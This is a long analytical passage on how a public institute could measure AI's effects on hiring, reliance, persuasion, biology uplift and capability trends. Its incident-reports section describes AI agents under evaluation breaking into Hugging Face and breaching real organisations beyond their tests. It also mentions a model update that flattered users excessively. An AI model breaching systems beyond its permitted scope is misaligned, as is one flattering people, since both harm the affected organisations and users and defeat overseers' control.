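The junior share of new hires is now 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is too early to blame AI for the decline. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the four countries between 2017 and 2025.

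Many occupations that AI could affect can also be done from home, so a study that measures only AI exposure or only remote work may attribute the effect of one to the other. When Lambert and Schindler examined them separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they examined both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

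Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found a link with AI. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and age.

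Both explanations could be partly right. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI cannot have started it. But Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which made it easier for AI to take them over later. If the firms that adopted remote work were also the first to adopt AI, few firms would have made only one of these changes, and researchers would struggle to separate their effects.

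The right government response to the decline in early-career hiring depends on its cause. If remote work is the cause, employers could bring trainees and their supervisors into the office on the same days. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls this a "much more manageable problem" than widespread displacement by AI. It also asks for detailed data on which workplaces use AI, so that researchers could compare firms with similar remote-work policies but different use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot currently make this comparison because ADP removes the firms' identities.

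A firm that trains fewer beginners now, whatever the reason, may later lack staff who can work without AI. Payroll records can show whether firms are employing fewer beginners. To find out whether firms then lack such staff, researchers would have to track the same professions for a decade and test what their members can do.

### What people use AI for

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job, while usage records show what people ask it to do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by work task. It also separates automation, in which people hand a task over, from uses that complement their own work.

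Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the index with the payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment in that age group, but was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This difference between types of use would be harder to explain if AI had nothing to do with the decline in junior jobs. Still, occupations with high automation scores may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

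The index has the limits of any one company's records. Claude's users may differ from other people, and Claude itself classified the conversations. The March 2025 release covered only the consumer product, but later ones also covered businesses that connect Claude to their own software, so a change between releases could come from a different mix of customers. The conversations also don't show what happened next, such as whether the user checked the answer or the employer left a job unfilled.

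Anthropic (2026) says it will publish more detailed figures more often and try to be an "early warning signal" of disruption. It can see patterns that outsiders cannot, but it also sells the product and decides what to release. A policy institute would want comparable records from several companies, if it could get them. Even those would leave out some important information. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Navigating the uncharted* that it lacks reliable data on how, why and to what effect people use advanced AI. It plans to track, among other things, uses that employers have not approved, which would not appear in a firm's purchasing records.

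A small share of use can also matter a great deal to the people concerned. OpenAI's economists found in 2025 that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of posts on a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. In the week after OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the change or about lost conversations. At least 406 of these (30 per cent) involved emotional engagement with the AI. Neither percentage measures how many people depend on a chatbot, since the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of complaints from people upset enough to post.

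### Experiments on persuasion and reliance

Usage records can show that people who talk to a chatbot every day are lonelier than others, but not whether the chatbot made them lonely. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to use the chatbot and others not to.

Persuasion is one of the clearest cases. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because the donations were real money, they are better evidence than a questionnaire about changed opinions. The result supports the claim that a machine can out-argue a skilled person, which is one step in how AI could weaken shared knowledge.

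The remaining steps need other evidence. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, but a political campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Rival campaigns would have chatbots too, and some of their effects might cancel out. A researcher could contact participants again after six months to see whether their changes of mind lasted, and could test what happens when two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person.

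Experiments on reliance have to measure what people can do once the AI is gone, because a student may solve more problems with a chatbot and still learn less. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI without safeguards can harm learning in high-school mathematics. The fall in clinicians' unaided tumour detection, described earlier, came from a similar comparison, though after only three months of AI use. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic calls the existing evidence on AI in workplaces "observational and short-term" and offers to fund experiments that assign AI systems at random to firms or teams, as well as trials of apprenticeships in professions where AI does the junior work.

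Assigning whole organisations matters because some effects do not appear in individuals. Colleagues can correct the mistakes of a doctor who has lost a skill, but only if they still have it themselves. An experiment that gave AI to half the doctors in each hospital would keep those colleagues in place and could underestimate the danger. Randomising by hospital would be more realistic, but it would need many hospitals and several years. Similarly, no study of separate individuals can show what happens to a country's beliefs when most of its people consult the same few models.

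Emotional reliance on AI companions is harder to study by experiment, since no researcher could ethically try to make a lonely teenager dependent. Studies of conversations and posts fill some of the gap, but their counts must be interpreted carefully. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), researchers looked for signs of emotional overreliance in transcripts of conversations with AI companions. Its percentages imply that 72 transcripts contained at least one sign. Claims that only the AI could meet the person's needs occurred 16 times, but in only five transcripts. An institute should count people as well as signs, because a rise in the number of such claims could mean either that many more people had become attached or that a few had become much more attached.

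*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots into seven themes. It found 1,553 posts about the AI always being available and 1,730 about experiencing dependence as a burden such as guilt or stigma. A post can belong to several themes, so adding the counts would include some posts more than once. The posts can help researchers learn what dependence feels like and what to ask in a survey, but they cannot show what share of teenagers is affected, because teenagers who never post are missing.

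### What a null result can rule out

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 participants to learn whether AI would help novices with laboratory biology skills that could also be used to make a pathogen. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent succeeded, against 6.6 per cent of those without it. The trial found no benefit from AI, but that does not show that AI gives no help.

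The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put AI ahead. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much such luck could matter:

- The observed difference is 5.2 minus 6.6, or −1.4 percentage points.
- Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the trial, is about 3.8 points.
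- The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about −8.8 to +6.1 points.

The trial's results are therefore compatible with AI hindering novices, making no difference, or nearly doubling the success rate, from 6.6 to almost 13 per cent. The formula is approximate with so few successes, and a calculation based on the ratio of the two rates allows for AI nearly tripling the success rate. The trial does rule out a dramatic effect, because a group of 77 would almost never produce only four successes if AI enabled 20 per cent of novices to succeed.

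Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Laboratory space and supervision make that expensive. It would be cheaper to also score each stage of the work, because more people complete a single stage than the whole task, and a difference is easier to detect when success is less rare. But help with one stage may not matter if almost everyone fails a later one.

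The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory result for 2026 models has appeared. A larger trial of the same models would not fill that gap. An institute could repeat the trial every year with current models, keeping the same tasks and scoring. Even if each trial was small, the series could show whether the benefit was growing. For now, the accurate summary for a minister is that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, and that a smaller benefit remains possible.

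### Incident reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

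A single incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Events in July, for example, disproved the claim that developers could always keep agents inside a test. It is much harder to learn from incidents how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

The first missing figure is the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose reported break-ins rise from 5 to 10 in a year while the number of tests rises from 1,000 to 4,000. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 5 per 1,000 tests to 2.5. The rate shows whether each test has become safer, and the count shows how many organisations suffered. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take off, but no regulator has an equivalent figure for tests of AI agents.

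Incident counts also depend on whether anyone notices the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The earliest of Anthropic's cases went undisclosed for about three months. Better monitoring would shorten such delays but also raise the number of known incidents, so a company that improved its safety could appear to be getting worse. A law requiring companies to report incidents would also raise that number in its first year.

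An institute also has to choose what to count. A database could record the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, as 700 incidents (one for each agent), or as one for each system the agents entered. A database that gave the attack the same weight as a chatbot's rude reply would be of little use for judging danger. An institute should record severity, the number of people affected and the time to detection separately instead of combining them into one score.

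Incident reports are worst at capturing gradual harm, such as a hospital's doctors slowly becoming less able to work without AI, because no single event prompts a report. Even harms with obvious victims are poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues note that criminal uses of AI-generated content, including scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

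### Forum posts as an early indicator

An early indicator is a measurable quantity expected to change before a harm becomes large. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses the employment of young workers in exposed occupations as an early indicator, because it may change before everyone else's. Dai and colleagues tried a method that can also find topics nobody had thought to monitor.

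Researchers collected 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a program to group the posts by recurring topics and an AI model to label the topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3 per cent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it grew from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both shares began to rise faster around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

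Such a pattern is easy to see in hindsight, so Dai and colleagues also replayed the posts in order, as if later posts were unknown. For each day, a statistical test checked whether a topic had become clearly more common than in earlier posts. The test for therapy raised its first alert on 29 October 2024. GPT-4o's emotional effects became a public controversy only in April 2025, nearly six months later, after OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter its users excessively.

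The method's lead over the press was much shorter on the narrower subject of chatbot therapy. Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article on it dated 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. OpenAI had also mentioned possible emotional reliance in its safety documentation for GPT-4o, published that August. But the early articles mostly told individual stories, and in October the forum could have added evidence that such stories were becoming more common.

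The replay also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose to follow therapy already knowing that it mattered. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and few officials would have known how to respond. When the program used only the topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy, probably because it could not yet recognise posts about therapy well enough.

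An alert about therapy does not by itself show harm either. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20 per cent also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. Some of these people may have been unable to afford a therapist. The forum's users are also probably not typical, since Reddit's users tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the population. An alert of this kind is a good reason to commission a representative survey, but not to restrict chatbots.

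### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an institute has an indicator that detects 80 per cent of real shifts, such as a lasting fall in the hiring of beginners, and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of quarters with no shift. If real shifts are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

Suppose the institute tracks the indicator in 25 countries for ten years, which gives 1,000 country-quarters, and a real shift is present in 5 per cent of them. The indicator signals a shift in 40 of the 50 quarters that have one, and in 95 of the 950 that don't. Of its 135 alarms, 40 are right, or about 30 per cent. The table shows what would raise that percentage.

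| Case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Fires wrongly in only 2% of quiet quarters | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Real shifts present in 20% of quarters | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Two independent indicators must both fire | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

Requiring two indicators to agree looks best, but it would miss 18 of the 50 real shifts, compared with 10 for a single indicator. It also works this well only if the two indicators' errors are unrelated. Payroll records and job advertisements would probably both respond to a recession or to remote work, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. A payroll series and a yearly test of doctors' unaided skill would be a better pair.

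Adding indicators without requiring them to agree makes false alarms more likely. If a dashboard has 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that quarter. Someone who wanted to alarm a minister could then nearly always find a figure to cite.

An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time can still be valuable. The chance of a real shift was 5 per cent before the alarm fired, so a shift is now about six times as likely. With 95 false alarms for every 40 correct ones, a response is worthwhile if its benefit when the alarm is right is more than about 2.4 times its cost when the alarm is wrong. A survey of employers would easily meet that condition, but a tax on automation might not, so the institute should wait for the survey results before recommending a tax.

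These error rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for indicators of AI's effects on society, because too few shifts have been confirmed to test the indicators against. Dai and colleagues set their test to have at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is much stricter than a 10 per cent chance in every quarter. They count an alarm as false only if the posts had not really become more common, so the 10 per cent limit does not cover real increases that turn out to be harmless.

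### Choosing indicators in advance

An institute can reduce these problems by deciding what to measure before it sees the results. To measure the loss of people who can work without AI, for example, it could track the share of new hires who are under 26 in a few professions exposed to AI.

The next task is to write down the exact measure, the comparison group and the level that counts as an alarm, since small choices can affect whether that level is reached. Brynjolfsson and colleagues earlier emphasised an estimate that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which gave a 13 per cent decline on data to July 2025. Their present, simpler measure gives 15 per cent at the same date. They explain the change openly and had good reasons for it, but an institute with an alarm level of 14 per cent would have raised the alarm only under the simpler measure. The institute should publish its choice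 beforehand and, if it later finds a better measure, report both for a year or two.

Before analyzing the data, the institute should also record what rival explanations predict, so that it is harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If AI is reducing junior hiring, the fall should be larger at firms that use more AI, even among firms with the same remote-work policy. The fall should instead vary with remote-work policy if remote work is responsible.

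Old data can show how an indicator would have behaved, including in years when nothing important happened. An indicator of junior hiring that was also triggered in every past recession would need a correction for the business cycle. An indicator must also change early enough to leave time for a response. If training a specialist takes seven years, an indicator that changes only when specialists become scarce is far too late, but one based on the number of trainees might be early enough.

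Each alarm level needs a planned response and someone responsible for carrying it out. After a first alarm, the institute might check the data and telephone 200 employers. If the calls confirmed the fall, it might ask the ministry for a full survey, and only after that advise on subsidised training posts. Without such a plan, officials may ignore the alarm or overreact to it.

An institute that studies lasting damage risks measuring only what is easy to measure. The AI Security Institute says it concentrates on harms that it can feasibly track, monitor and mitigate. That is sensible for a team with limited staff, but a slow loss of citizens' influence over their government might never qualify, since no payroll company or forum records it. An institute should therefore publish a list of the harms for which it has no usable indicator. Otherwise a minister could take the absence of reported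 harm as evidence that none is occurring.

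## Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do

Most routes to long-term harm depend on capabilities that nobody has built yet, so an institute has to estimate when those might arrive as well as measure how people use AI now. Counting the doctors who still work without AI, for example, would not show when AI systems will be able to do their jobs.

It helps to state each capability as a test. For example, a forecaster could put a date on "An AI system takes disputed benefit claims from application to appeal without help, and makes no more errors than experienced officials", but not on "AI replaces civil servants", because people would never agree that the latter had happened. Once it has a test, the institute can look for past measurements of something similar and extend the trend. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at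 a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR has more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50 and 80 per cent.

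Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points determine the whole curve. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.59), which gives these values:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
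|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

The last two rows are only extrapolations, because the suite had hardly any tasks that long.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an AI agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance at each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

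Progress can appear faster or slower depending on the success rate an institute chooses. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later, the 50 per cent horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. A ministry that wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80 per cent horizon, or one at a higher success rate. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

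### Why the measurement became unreliable at 16 hours

METR can locate a model's limit only if its test suite contains tasks that the model fails. The longest tasks took people about 16 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left METR with little evidence for an upper bound on the model's ability. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to more than 60, a range of three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

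*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, presents new tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure comes from the press and has no confidence interval, so it is only a rough starting point for a forecast, but it is a better one than the longest task length the old test suite could measure.

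### Extending the trend to a month of work

Suppose a scenario requires AI systems that can complete a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. If systems can complete 16-hour tasks, the task length they can handle must grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings, and if they can complete tasks that take a 40-hour week, it must double about 2.1 times.

The answer then depends on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a calculation error, which lowered some recent values, so 89 days is best treated as the fast end of the range. A common estimate between these two figures is four months.

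| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 167 | From 40 hours to 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, the right-hand column puts month-long tasks between March and November 2027.

This assumes that horizons keep growing at a constant rate. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will later level off also looks exponential at first, so a good fit cannot rule out a plateau. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Developers could raise spending on it very quickly while it was a small share of their computing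 budgets, but not once it is a large one.

The table also assumes that a 50 per cent success rate is enough. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours, two doublings below its 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, systems would therefore reach an 80 per cent chance of completing a month-long task eight months after they reach a 50 per cent chance.

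It is not obvious what counts as a month-long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. Much of an official's work in a month may also consist of short, separate tasks, which AI could take over well before its time horizon reached a month. Other work may take a month because it involves waiting for colleagues, which METR's tasks do not include.

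### Why a benchmark date is not a date of social effect

METR warns against reading a horizon as a forecast of automated jobs. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), tested other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at different levels.

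Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because the same flaws affect old and new models alike. They would matter more for the trend if training improves models mainly at tasks that a program can score. The November update gives some evidence of this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

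Companies' own records are closer to real work than benchmarks are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published how often AI succeeds at in-house tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length, since an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR pays.

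If real work improves at the same rate as the benchmark, the 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, amounts to a lag of 20 months, and an institute can add that delay to its forecast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. A few months of data from one company can't settle the question, but this series deserves at least as much attention as METR's chart.

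Knowing when AI systems will gain a capability would not be enough to predict when it will affect society, because criminals can use a new system long before a tax office adopts it.

### Measuring AI that does AI research

All these trends could steepen if AI systems speed up AI research. At the extreme, AI would design its own successors without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Companies have begun to publish measures of how close they are to that point.

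OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and Naam's figure of 16 minutes, which comes from the same company's data, could both be right, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still succeed on fewer than 80 per cent of those that take an hour.

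Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this index, unpublished test results and interviews with staff. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

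Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several alternatives, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's range and Anthropic's earlier figure.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
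| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |

The 1.4 figure suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam makes the same point about Anthropic's public models, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. But METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

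Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company's overall speed-up could be modest. Thomas Kwa argues that work other than coding can limit what faster coding achieves, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. If coding took up half the time of a research project and AI made only that half 12 times as fast, the project would take 54 per cent of its former time. It would go 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its pace.

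Each company measures itself, and outsiders can check only what it lets them see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

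Outside review has still challenged Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, the company said that its models had not yet reached the point where they would double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

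METR has also tried a measure it can use without any company's permission. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The test needs repeating with newer models, since none of the six was as recent as GPT-6 Astra, but it shows how AI can be useful for small improvements and still be a poor substitute for a research team.

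### Why forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts of "advanced AI" range from next year to the next century, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including conversation and a video game | August 2028 |
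| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

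The two AI Impacts dates came from the same survey of 2,778 researchers. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. Their answers evidently depended on the wording, so a minister who heard only one date would get a misleading idea of what researchers believe.

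The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI will exist before 2100 and, assuming it will, named 2050 as the date by which it is as likely as not to exist. Someone who held both views would see a 40 per cent chance of it by 2050 and would reach 50 per cent only at a later date.

Forecasters disagree about more than definitions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's view that the explosion will probably happen "in 2027 after all", which implies that AI could soon do most research. The median member of the institute's panel evidently expects the remaining obstacles to take far longer. They disagree about whether AI's success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks that require judgement, and about how much slow steps, such as experiments, will delay research.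 An institute can collect evidence on both questions.

### How past forecasts have fared

The *AI 2027* scenario came out in 2025, and its forecasts at first looked much too fast. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that one of its projections put the 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, reached 66 minutes. But on Naam's figures, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than projected.

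The scenario now looks too fast by one measure and too slow by another. Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Another group measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, in terms of the time a person would need to solve it. They had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40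 minutes, though the model solved so many of their test problems that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

These cases do not show how often forecasts succeed, because people discuss striking errors more than dull successes. An institute should therefore publish its own forecasts with the exact measure and date, and score all of them. Recording errors in months would be useful, because a ministry can better judge how far to trust the next forecast if the last one was recorded as "four months late" rather than "wrong".

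### Planning with several scenarios

Since no single date is reliable, an institute could plan around the three possibilities for 2030 described earlier, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, say that a shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and that AI that speeds up AI research could cause acceleration. The institute could quantify each possibility. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

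| Scenario | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 12 months | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2032 |
| Steady | 4 months | May 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Faster | 4 months, then 10% less each time | May 2027 | Early 2028 |

The steady and faster scenarios give the same date for month-long tasks and diverge only later, so AI systems completing such tasks would not show which scenario was correct. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 40 months (4 divided by 0.1), and the horizon becomes infinite in January 2030. This result should not be taken literally, because experiments and new data centres take time. The institute would have to decide where acceleration stops and explain why.

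The scenarios matter most where they lead to different decisions. If a new law takes four years, work that begins now would finish before AI systems can do year-long tasks in the slower scenario, but long after that point in the other two. Keeping trained staff in hospitals, by contrast, makes sense in all three.

The institute should also decide in advance what evidence would change its forecast. A single model below the trend would be weak evidence of a slowdown, given confidence intervals as wide as those for Opus 4.6. Several leading models in a row below the trend would be better evidence, if the test suite still contained tasks they failed. The faster scenario would become more likely if AI's success on real work at OpenAI and Google began to grow as quickly as its benchmark scores, or if AI agents beat human researchers at budgets far above $3,300.

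Suppose the institute gives the slower, steady and faster scenarios probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. It puts the chance that METR's staff will find an AI-designed evaluation useful within six months at 10 per cent in the slower scenario, 30 per cent in the steady one and 60 per cent in the faster one. If they did find one useful, the probability of the faster scenario would rise from 25 to 46 per cent, and that of the slower one would fall to 8 per cent. If they did not, the probability of the faster scenario would fall to 15 per cent, and that of the slower one would rise to 33 per cent. The inputs are judgements, so the institute should record them before the results arrive, as it would with its early indicators.

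According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure to track, its models' perplexity before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Using it avoids running out of difficult tasks, but it is hard to infer from perplexity what a model could do in a tax office, and OpenAI would again be measuring its own models.

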